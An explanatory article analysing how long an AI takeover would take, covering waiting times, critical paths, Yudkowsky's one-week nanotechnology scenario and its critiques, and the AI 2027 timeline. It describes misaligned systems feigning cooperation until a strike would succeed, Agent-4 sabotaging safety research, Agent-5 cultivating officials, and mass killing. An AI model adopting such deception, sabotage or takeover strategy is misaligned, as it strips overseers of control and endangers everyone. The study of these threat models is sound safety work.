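# How Long an AI Takeover Would Take: Steps, Durations and Waiting Times in the Main Scenarios

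## What a takeover plan is and how its length is measured

An AI takeover is a possible event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people can no longer take that control back. People may or may not survive it. No takeover has happened, so estimates of how long one would take come from written scenarios and from reasoning about how fast factories, laboratories and governments can move. These estimates range from about a week to several decades, partly because writers disagree and partly because they measure different things and call all of them the time a takeover takes.

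### Misalignment and loss of control

Most accounts of a takeover begin with a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. This definition is broad enough to include minor faults. For example, a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings in training is misaligned, but it poses no threat to any government.

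A takeover also requires a system able to gain control and goals that control would serve. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the standard argument that control would serve a great many goals. Whatever a system's goals are, people who could change them or destroy the system are an obstacle, and extra resources usually help. The paper presents this argument as worth serious attention, but not as a proof.

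Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the end state of an AI takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He said AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but counted a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if they did not.

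The related term "loss of control" is often left vague. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature uses it without explaining what control is or what people would lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. Only the case where regaining control is impossible is a takeover in the strict sense, because a takeover is not complete if people could still regain control, even with terrible losses.

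The length of a takeover is measured up to the point of no return, the moment after which people could no longer regain control. This point often comes long before the last step. For example, a scenario may end in catastrophe in its fifth year, although AI systems already ran the power grid and the armed forces in its second. That takeover was over in year two, so a figure of five years would overstate how long people had to react.

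### Four kinds of scenario

A threat model describes how a harm would come about, including who acts, by what route and in what order. Threat models for takeover fall roughly into four groups.

In a fast takeover, a system far more capable than any person or state goes from its first hostile step to irreversible control within days or weeks. In a takeover after a build-up, AI systems spend years gaining money, machinery and trust, usually with people's eager help, before turning against them. Gradual loss of control requires no plan. Companies and states hand over one decision after another because AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, until nobody can reverse the process. A government, an army or a court may also give AI systems formal authority through its own procedures. In that case, the questions are how long the institution needs to hand over the authority and whether it could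 still withdraw it.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* makes a related distinction between "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Researchers have focused mostly on active scenarios that nobody intended. These are also easier to time, because a hostile plan has a first step. Passive loss of control has no obvious beginning, so any estimate of its duration depends on a starting point the writer chooses.

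### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

An invented case shows how the measures differ. A misaligned system behaves well for four years, then carries out a six-step plan in five months to secure a supply of computing power for the next thousand years.

This takeover takes five months of clock time, meaning the time people would experience from the first hostile step to the last. The system can do far more thinking in that period than a person could. If it thinks fifty times as fast as a human, it can do nearly twenty-one years' worth. That helps greatly when a step is held up by a lack of ideas, but very little when the step depends on a slow physical process, such as concrete setting.

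The plan has six steps. A step here is a change in the world that must be complete before the next one can begin. The number of steps is a poor guide to duration, since six steps might take an afternoon or a century, and it also depends on how finely the writer divides the story.

Waiting time is the period in which a misaligned system behaves well because acting later has a better chance of success. In this case it is four years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, expects such a period. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* says that an artificial superintelligence would give no cause for concern until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. Waiting is also risky, because developers might retrain the system or a rival might overtake it. The hazard rate is the chance per month of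 losing the opportunity, given that it has lasted so far. The same takeover is four years and five months long if the waiting time is included, or five months long if measured from the first hostile step.

Another measure is the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a system must work out the consequences of what it does now. The system in the example could have followed a simple rule, such as behaving well for as long as people are able to switch it off, and worked out the six steps only at the end. It would then have needed only five months of foresight, or less if it planned each step as it came, even though events ran for more than four years from its first day.

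A system's horizon of concern is how far into the future it cares about outcomes, which here is a thousand years. *Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. Caring about the distant future is separate from being able to plan for it, and many people worry about the climate in 2200 without having any plans that extend past next summer.

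A system's horizon of concern limits how long its plan or its period of good behaviour can usefully be, but a long horizon does not require a long plan. A system that cares only about the coming week gains nothing from a five-month plan or four years of good behaviour. This is why long-range goals are so prominent in the literature. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes deceptive alignment, the classic worry, as a case in which systems hold long-term or broadly scoped objectives and try to hide them, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists goals that reach beyond the current training task among its conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a milder example. An AI system that helps to plan a city wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout, so it fabricates polls in favour of its plan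 and hides complaints. The paper classes this as a long-horizon goal and holds that such goals make misalignment harder to address. Even with such a goal, the deception itself might take an afternoon.

### When a takeover might come is another matter

None of the five quantities is a date, although much of the public discussion concerns dates. For example, Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia, reported that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a recent Toronto lecture. Wells records his estimate as "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

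These are forecasts of when a takeover will happen, not of how long it will take. The three-year warning is equally consistent with a takeover that lasts one week in October 2029 and one that begins quietly in early 2027 and takes two and a half years.

A few days after the lecture, Christiano gave more figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the chance of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. The host's summary, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year. The length of a takeover can't be inferred from the gap between these figures. Such a system might still need time to take over, but it might also have acceptable goals, or be hostile and still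 waiting.

### Bostrom's phases and the speed of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known outline of a takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes the outline's four phases.

1. Before criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, at first with a great deal of human help.
2. During self-improvement, the system becomes the main force behind its own progress, and its abilities climb steeply.
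3. In covert preparation, it works out a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if it has to, escapes from human control.
4. Open action begins when the system is strong enough to do without secrecy. It may start with an attack that removes human opposition.

A measurement of how long the hostile steps take would normally start during the covert phase, which also includes any time the system spends waiting. Bostrom doesn't say how long that phase lasts. The book's famous time ranges are for the "takeoff", the period from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

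Bostrom reasons about the takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected effort to rise sharply once machines neared human level, because investors would put in more money and the system would begin to contribute to its own improvement. The "crossover" is the point at which the system supplies most of the effort. Bostrom concluded that, with recalcitrance steady or falling, a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

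The argument has had critics from the start. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading guide, objects that a project attracting growing interest is still far from big enough to rival the rest of the world in producing its own inputs. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, for example, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time, so the feedback would be very weak. The guide also reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* goes further and calls a takeoff of days or hours absurd, partly because research projects take longer than that and partly because AI had made slow, steady progress for sixty years. The appeal to slow progress is less convincing now. In the podcast interview, as Constantin reports, Christiano pointed to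 hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. The point about the pace of physical research does not depend on AI's past progress having been slow.

A takeover can be much slower or much faster than the takeoff. A system might become superintelligent in a week and still need years before it could do without people, if its plan requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves if every human died. Alternatively, abilities might grow over thirty years, and AI systems that by then run most of the economy might seize control in a weekend. Takeoff speed affects the length of a takeover only indirectly, because a slow takeoff gives governments time to prepare and lets several rival systems develop together.

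### The classification by Clarke and Martin

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios. The oldest is the "brain in a box", in which a single system becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like today's. Christiano wrote three others: the two parts of "What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story". "Flash economy" and "Production Web" are by the researcher Andrew Critch, and "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage" is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI 2027 scenario.

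Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to tell the seven scenarios apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and where the systems' goals come from. The goals may follow faithfully from a badly chosen training objective (outer misalignment) or may be something unrelated that the system picked up in training (inner misalignment). Duration is not one of the three variables, but the post discusses when each takeover becomes irreversible.

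| Scenario | AI progress | Systems that take over | When control is gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | After the system's intelligence explosion |
| Flash economy | Jump over several months | Many | By about the second year |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Incremental | Many | No single moment |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Incremental | Many | Sooner than in part 1 |
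| Production Web | Incremental | Many | Sooner still |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Incremental | Many | During a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff | Rapid, without a jump | One | When one system has pulled far enough ahead to defeat all opposition |

Scenario labels can mislead. Clarke and Martin class Critch's "Flash economy" as fast because several systems become superintelligent within months, but the scenario lasts years. The first year looks wonderful to people living through it, with free housing and food for much of humanity. Only in the second year does dependence on the machine economy become so complete that opposition is futile, and the resources people need to survive run out later still. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff has no sudden jump, but it ends much as the brain-in-a-box scenario does.

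In the incremental scenarios, the further a system's goals are from what people want, the sooner the point of no return arrives, other things being equal. A system with goals unrelated to human approval only needs to make sure that people cannot take control back. That takes less sophistication than taking control unnoticed while keeping the world looking good by human measures, so the system can do it earlier.

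The seven scenarios do not cover every possibility. Clarke and Martin cite a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that asked them to assume AI causes an existential catastrophe. The median respondent gave the brain in a box and the two parts of "What failure looks like" a combined probability of 50%. The rest went to other scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse.

### The critical path

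Project managers measure a plan's length by its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. This chain sets the shortest possible total time. Adding up the length of every stage would overstate the total, because some stages can run at the same time.

As an invented example, suppose a takeover needs two months of preparation. Four months of laboratory work and thirty months of factory building can then start at the same time. Once both are finished, the action takes one month.

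total = 2 + max(4, 30) + 1 = 33 months

The stages add up to 37 months of work, but the plan takes 33 because the four months of laboratory work happen during the 30 months of factory building. If a brilliant system halved the laboratory work, the plan would still take 33 months. The laboratory work could also finish 26 months late without delaying the plan. Halving the factory building would cut the total to 18 months. Once factory building takes less than four months, the laboratory work is the longer of the two, and building factories faster can't bring the total below seven months.

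Much of the disagreement over durations is about the factory term in such a sum. A writer who thinks a takeover needs no new factories, because people can be tricked into supplying everything, drops the thirty months and gets a total of seven. Anyone who thinks new factories are necessary has to estimate how quickly industry can grow. If a stock of robots doubles every six months, it doubles five times in thirty months, which turns a thousand robots into 32,000. Greater intelligence helps here only if it shortens the doubling time. An irreducible stage is a stage on the critical path that more intelligence or more copies of the system would shorten very little. A plan that contains one takes at least as long as that stage, however capable the system is.

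### What scenarios can prove

Scenarios are illustrations written to be plausible, rather than measurements. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Kokotajlo, calls AI 2027 a "narrative forecast". The phrase suits most of this literature, in which an author decides what happens each month and tries to keep the sequence believable. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

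Concrete scenarios can still be useful. MIRI presents them as a way to correct false assumptions, such as the assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively after a superintelligence is released. One believable short route undermines the claim that every route is long, but it doesn't show how long a typical takeover would take. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might well find a quicker way than any human author, so a written scenario can only show that a takeover could go at least that fast. Even that holds only if the scenario leaves out no necessary step and each step would really work in the time the author allows.

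Direct evidence is unlikely to show soon how long a takeover would take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers still lack evidence on how to measure the timeframe of emerging AI risks. But companies have built factories before, and laboratories know how long their experiments run, so estimates for parts of a critical path can use recorded times even where the plan as a whole is guesswork.

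## Takeover in days or weeks, and whether experiments can go that fast

The shortest well-known estimate for an AI takeover is about a week. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who described a system that invents a new technology, builds it and becomes independent of people before anyone can respond. Whether that could happen depends partly on how fast an AI can think, how many experiments the new technology needs and how long each one takes.

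### Yudkowsky's one-week estimate

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the estimate in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had completed a draft by August 2006, fourteen years before AI's breakthrough on the scientific problem the plan begins with.

In the plan, the system designs molecular parts on a computer, orders them from outside suppliers and has a person assemble them into a primitive machine. It then uses that machine to build a better one, repeating the process until it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself.

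Yudkowsky wrote tentatively that the sequence would take "imaginably, on the order of a week", and added that the scenario was only something he had thought of. He counted the week from the moment when a fast intelligence could first solve the protein folding problem, which means working out the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into. The estimate therefore excludes all the AI development before that moment and whatever the system does with nanotechnology afterwards. He called the goal "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He expected what followed to be quick, with events running at the AI's pace.

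He assumed that the system thinks a million times as fast as a person, so in one week it could do about 19,000 years' worth of human thinking. The post is then one of the slowest parts of the plan, which is why his suggestions for shortening the plan include faster courier delivery.

Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well. The essay gives no total duration. He writes that defeat could look like everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second", but months of preparation could come first.

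### What has to go right

The plan fits into a week only if outside suppliers deliver within days, thinking replaces nearly all trial and error, and each new machine works almost immediately. If an order takes three days to arrive, a week allows only two orders in a row, so the system can correct only one failed design.

The plan also needs several working designs in succession, because each machine helps build the next. If five designs must work on the first try and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

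Yudkowsky accounts for this in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that can build it must be able to solve problems very unlike those it trained on. The ability he has in mind includes succeeding in few attempts. It is unclear whether any amount of intelligence would be enough for that.

He thinks so mainly because he believes people underestimate how far intelligence can go. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes the range from a village idiot to Einstein as a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

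AlphaZero is weak evidence about how fast laboratory experiments can go. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this point in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a critique of the nanotechnology scenario.

Yudkowsky's argument also has some internal tension. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that humanity would solve the alignment problem within a hundred years if it had unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. *Contra EY*, a response to the scenario, asks in its title whether AGI could destroy people without trial and error. If first attempts at hard new problems usually fail, the AI's plan faces the same difficulty. A defender can reply that the AI would be far more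 intelligent than people, but then the whole argument depends on how far intelligence can replace testing.

Engineers sometimes manage without exact prediction. Nobody can predict every swirl of water in a pipe, but the pipe works because the flow stays within known bounds. Finding designs that are reliable in this way usually takes many experiments, as it did for the transistor.

### Protein folding since 2020

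Yudkowsky's timeline starts when an AI solves protein folding, which AI has now largely done. According to *AI makes huge progress predicting how proteins fold* (2020), published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, the problem had seemed likely to frustrate computational chemists for many decades before deep learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then learned to predict most protein shapes well, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. Six years after the breakthrough, no AI system has built molecular nanotechnology.

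Yudkowsky counts AlphaFold in his favour. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and he remarks in *AGI Ruin* that people raise this objection less often now. He was right on this point, because AlphaFold, a narrow program without general intelligence, solved a problem that had looked decades away.

The lack of a follow-up in the six years since AlphaFold does not refute his one-week estimate either. The estimate concerned a very fast general intelligence that could solve protein folding, and no such system has existed. AlphaFold predicts shapes, but it cannot make plans or order anything. The lack of a follow-up does show that protein folding was not the only serious obstacle. Designing parts that fit together, respond to instructions and keep working is much harder than predicting the shape of one protein, because the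 designer must also predict how each part will behave among the others.

AlphaFold also depended on laboratory work. It could predict protein structures without new experiments because DeepMind had trained it on the many structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Nobody has built a molecular factory, so there is no comparable collection of measurements for its parts.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

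*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, gives a well-known list of reasons why a very intelligent system would still have to wait. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. His essay is about the benefits of AI, but the limits he describes also apply to harmful projects.

He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He compares intelligence with other inputs to production. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a project waiting for an experiment may gain little from more intelligence. The table lists his five limits, with an assessment of whether each would hold back a misaligned system.

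| Limit | Example | Would it hold back a misaligned system? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Yes |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories about particles but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Yes, unless existing data already contain the answer |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Yes |
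| Constraints from humans | Laws, rules for clinical trials, people's habits | Partly, since it could break rules but might have to avoid notice |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computation uses a minimum of energy | Yes |

Amodei applies these limits to biology, where he thinks more than half of progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells. He estimates that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years.

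He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same hundredfold acceleration as a hundred in one, but it leaves more time to wait for results. Experiments and new equipment take a minimum time, and researchers have to go through several rounds to learn things that they cannot deduce. Ten years leave time for many rounds, with thousands of projects side by side, while one year leaves time for only a few, however many projects there are.

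In one of the fastest cases in medicine, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough, but he still allows about a year from start to finish for future drugs that work very well. A misaligned system could ignore the approval process, but this would remove only the delay caused by rules.

Amodei thinks an AI might overcome some of these limits over time. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build instruments to collect missing data. He says he could easily be wrong, and his tenfold figure is a guess. But his argument would hold even if AI thought much faster than he assumes. If experiments take up most of the time, a system that thinks a million times as fast as a person would finish only a little sooner than one that thinks a hundred times as fast.

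### The critique of the nanotechnology route

titotal's critique looks at what happened when scientists tried to develop something like the technology in Yudkowsky's scenario. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build diamond-like materials by putting atoms in place mechanically. It planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. By titotal's account, the work seems to have ended in the early 2010s, before anyone had placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

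Almost all of the group's work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms and found that the better of two versions failed four times out of five. A later, more detailed simulation found that the same tool worked every time. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface. The diamond kept damaging the microscope's tip, which was slow to repair. Without clear images, the team could not have known whether it had placed an atom correctly. It switched to silicon, which went much better. A week-long schedule leaves no time for unexpected practical problems like this, which titotal says theoreticians easily miss.

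titotal guesses that nanofactories, if they are possible at all, are at least sixty years away at the current rate of research. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would shorten sixty years to six. Research would have to go more than 3,000 times as fast to fit sixty years of it into one week. Such forecasts are unreliable, and the optimists' record is poor too. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

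Kokotajlo, of AI 2027, replied under the post that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years or less, not how fast humans were researching it. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory-like technology, but only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials, since many other materials might be good enough.

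titotal answered with a dilemma. If the AI systems rely on people in a laboratory, the work goes at a human pace. If they want a laboratory without people, people first have to build it, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo disagreed on both counts. People who simply carried out instructions would not slow the work to a human pace, he thought. With an obedient country behind them, the systems might build an automated laboratory in less than a year or in a couple of years, and would not need more than a few.

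Both writers admitted they were guessing. Still, even Kokotajlo's defence of the nanotechnology route concerns a timeline of a few years and starts with a million superintelligences and a whole country's help, so it doesn't support the one-week figure.

Other readers argued about how much the failure of one technology should matter. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of the post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader imagined a woman who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter thought people should then trust her prediction somewhat less. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example. In either case, the estimate of a week was for one particular technology. If a superintelligence would find some other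 route, there is no particular reason to expect that route to take a week as well.

### Replacing experiments with thinking

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares discuss the objection about experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a civilization that thinks a thousand times as fast as people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times as fast as before.

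They then argue that a clever system could shorten the hour in the shop too. It might realize that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests at once, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and use its spare thinking time to separate the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, and skip the test. On the same site, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* concludes that physical tests would probably not hinder a superintelligence much.

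Suppose, for example, that a project needs 30 successive experiments of 4 days each, and human researchers spend 10 days thinking after each one.

human researchers: 30 × (4 + 10) = 420 days

instant thinking: 30 × 4 = 120 days

The project goes 3.5 times as fast, and even faster thinking can't bring it below 120 days. Going faster requires shorter experiments or fewer rounds. With one-day experiments, for example, the project would take 30 days.

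Running experiments side by side reduces the number of rounds, but each further reduction requires a larger increase in the number of experiments. *AGI Ruin* notes that the answer to one yes-or-no question (one bit of information) can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Thirty answers can therefore pick out one possibility from 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose the right setting for a machine is one of a billion positions on a scale, and each four-day experiment shows only whether it is above or below the position tested. Three experiments at once divide the scale into four parts, and 63 divide it into 64.

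| Experiments at once | Rounds | Days | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| 63 | 5 | 20 | 315 |
| 1,023 | 3 | 12 | 3,069 |
| 32,767 | 2 | 8 | 65,534 |
| About 1 billion | 1 | 4 | About 1 billion |

Cutting the project from 120 days to 60 requires running only 15 more experiments at once. Cutting it from 12 days to 8 requires over 60,000 more, and finishing within a week would require running about a billion at once.

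Better use of existing data could change this greatly. If the system could work out from old results that the right setting was one of about a thousand positions, it would need only ten more answers, which it could get in a single four-day round of 1,023 experiments. Whether a week is enough therefore depends largely on how much of the answer people have already recorded without noticing. They had recorded a great deal about protein shapes, but the records are likely to be much thinner for machines unlike anything in existence.

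The example also makes parallel work look easier than it would be in real research, because the system knows from the start which questions to test. When a machine fails for a reason that nobody foresaw, the system can work out what to test next only after the failure. If each machine builds the next, the system also cannot test the second machine until the first one works. Yudkowsky would answer that each machine makes the following tests faster, so the early rounds take up most of the time. But those early rounds can still go only as fast as couriers can deliver and people can work by hand.

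Simulation could replace some experiments, but it also takes time. Physicists cannot solve the exact quantum equations for most materials, so they use approximations. With one common method, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute, the same computer needs about 17 hours for 1,000 electrons and nearly two years for 10,000. A more accurate method, whose computation grows with the fourth power, might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and nearly two years for 1,000. More computers would help, and so would learned shortcuts such as AlphaFold, but those shortcuts need training data. One commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* argued that an AI would need far more computing power to invent nanotechnology, and would need nanotechnology to get that computing power.

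Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that people expected the project to take fifteen years, but it finished two years early, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years using improved methods. This shows that the pace can rise sharply once researchers remove a bottleneck, but also that reaching that point can take about eleven years. An AI might get there much sooner, but developing better instruments also takes experiments.

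### Where AI saves scientists time

titotal wrote that in their own research in 2023, AI saved time mainly on desk work, with ChatGPT making coding a little faster and helping with bureaucratic applications. Moriarty suggested that machine learning could also speed up slow laboratory jobs, such as preparing the tip of a microscope or positioning single atoms. titotal agreed that this could shorten parts of the experimental process, but expected people would still have to prepare samples and work out why experiments failed.

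Faster desk work shortens a project only if the desk work was holding it up. Suppose AI saves a scientist eight hours in a forty-hour week. If all of that time went into finishing sooner, a five-year project would take four years. If most of the project was spent waiting for experiments, it would finish only slightly sooner, and the scientist might spend the spare hours on new hypotheses that nobody has time to test. Testing would then be the bottleneck, as in the worked example, where removing the ten days of thinking still leaves the four-day experiments.

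AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, and experience with an assistant can't show how fast a superintelligence with its own laboratories would work. Such a system could also choose more carefully which ideas to test. But AI's recent record in mathematics is a poor guide to the speed of laboratory science, because a mathematician can check a proof on a computer without waiting for anything to grow, react or be delivered.

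### Research that people finish first

The need for experiments limits how soon a new technology can exist. It lengthens the takeover itself only if the experiments come after the first hostile step. People might do the research first, for ordinary reasons. If Amodei is right, companies and universities will use AI to make decades of progress within 5 to 10 years, and they may build many automated laboratories along the way. A misaligned system could help with this work, wait until a powerful technology worked, and then need only days to use it against people.

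A patient system might also accept a slower plan. One commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* thought that weeks of simulation would not seem long to an AI that could work undetected, and that even months or years might be tolerable if it kept up with its rivals. The longer the work took, the more likely several AI systems would be to race each other and make attempts with little chance of success. People would also have more time to notice. titotal thinks they would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked for it, and Kokotajlo agreed that secrecy would probably make the work significantly harder.

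Kokotajlo added that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, AI systems would probably have better ways to take over. A plan that uses existing factories, armies and institutions needs few new experiments. Its length depends on how quickly the system can gain control of them and, if it plans to do without people, how quickly it can build robots.

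## Dated scenarios of takeover within one to three years

Two scenarios from 2025 put calendar dates on a takeover. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), AI systems win the trust of governments, build a robot industry and kill people only once they no longer need them. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025), the attack comes first and the industry is built afterwards. The time from the first hostile step to the death of nearly everyone is about 33 months in *AI 2027* and about ten months in Clymer's story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) contains a similar story about a system called Sable, but gives only the order of events, not dates.

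### Three months to the loss of control

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the "race" ending, in which AI takes over, by following what they found most plausible. In the second ending, "slowdown", OpenBrain switches to a design that people can monitor, and a group of people keeps control.

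By March 2027, OpenBrain's systems can do the work of its best programmers. Agent-4, the first system that deliberately works against the company, arrives in September. Some 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of human thinking every week. Agent-4 holds back the safety research that might expose it and plans to make the next system, Agent-5, loyal to itself, but it doesn't try to escape from the company's computers.

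OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of sabotage almost at once, in September, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In AI 2027, the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. In December, Agent-5 starts advising cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. AI 2027 says it could plausibly launch an open coup at this point, but that this would be risky because people could probably still switch it off if they tried. So Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and lets its influence grow. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

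The takeover in the strict sense therefore takes about three months, from September to December. That figure depends partly on how fast AI research goes. The authors write that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If the same range applied to these three months, they could last from 18 days to 15 months.

The timing of a takeover also depends on how quickly officials come to trust the system, which is harder to estimate. In AI 2027, procurement rules and bureaucracy slow the US defence department's use of AI in late 2026, but by the end of 2027 the country's leaders talk to the AI system Agent-5 for hours every day. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that he expected the government to adopt such systems somewhat later than the company developing them, but that officials would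 feel pressure to use them once they saw how much more others were getting done. If a government took a year to reach that level of trust, the point of no return might come a year later, even if the AI were just as capable.

### Thirty months of building

After December 2027, the system mainly lacks machinery. In the first half of 2028, the Agent-5 group does a century of thinking, about 200 times as fast as calendar time, but it does not build factories 200 times as fast.

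The United States and China each open special economic zones in which AI plans production and ordinary permits don't apply. At first people do much of the building, while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month, though whether industry could grow that fast is disputed.

In 2029 the United States and China end their arms race with a treaty to replace their leading AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone. The treaty is a sham, because both countries' AIs were misaligned and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. Meanwhile, people have cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, and they grow more trusting as the weeks pass quietly.

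By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones, and for about three months it spreads into areas where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, most of them within hours. By 2035 its industry has spread through the solar system.

September 2027 to December 2027: 3 months

December 2027 to mid-2030: 30 months

total: 33 months

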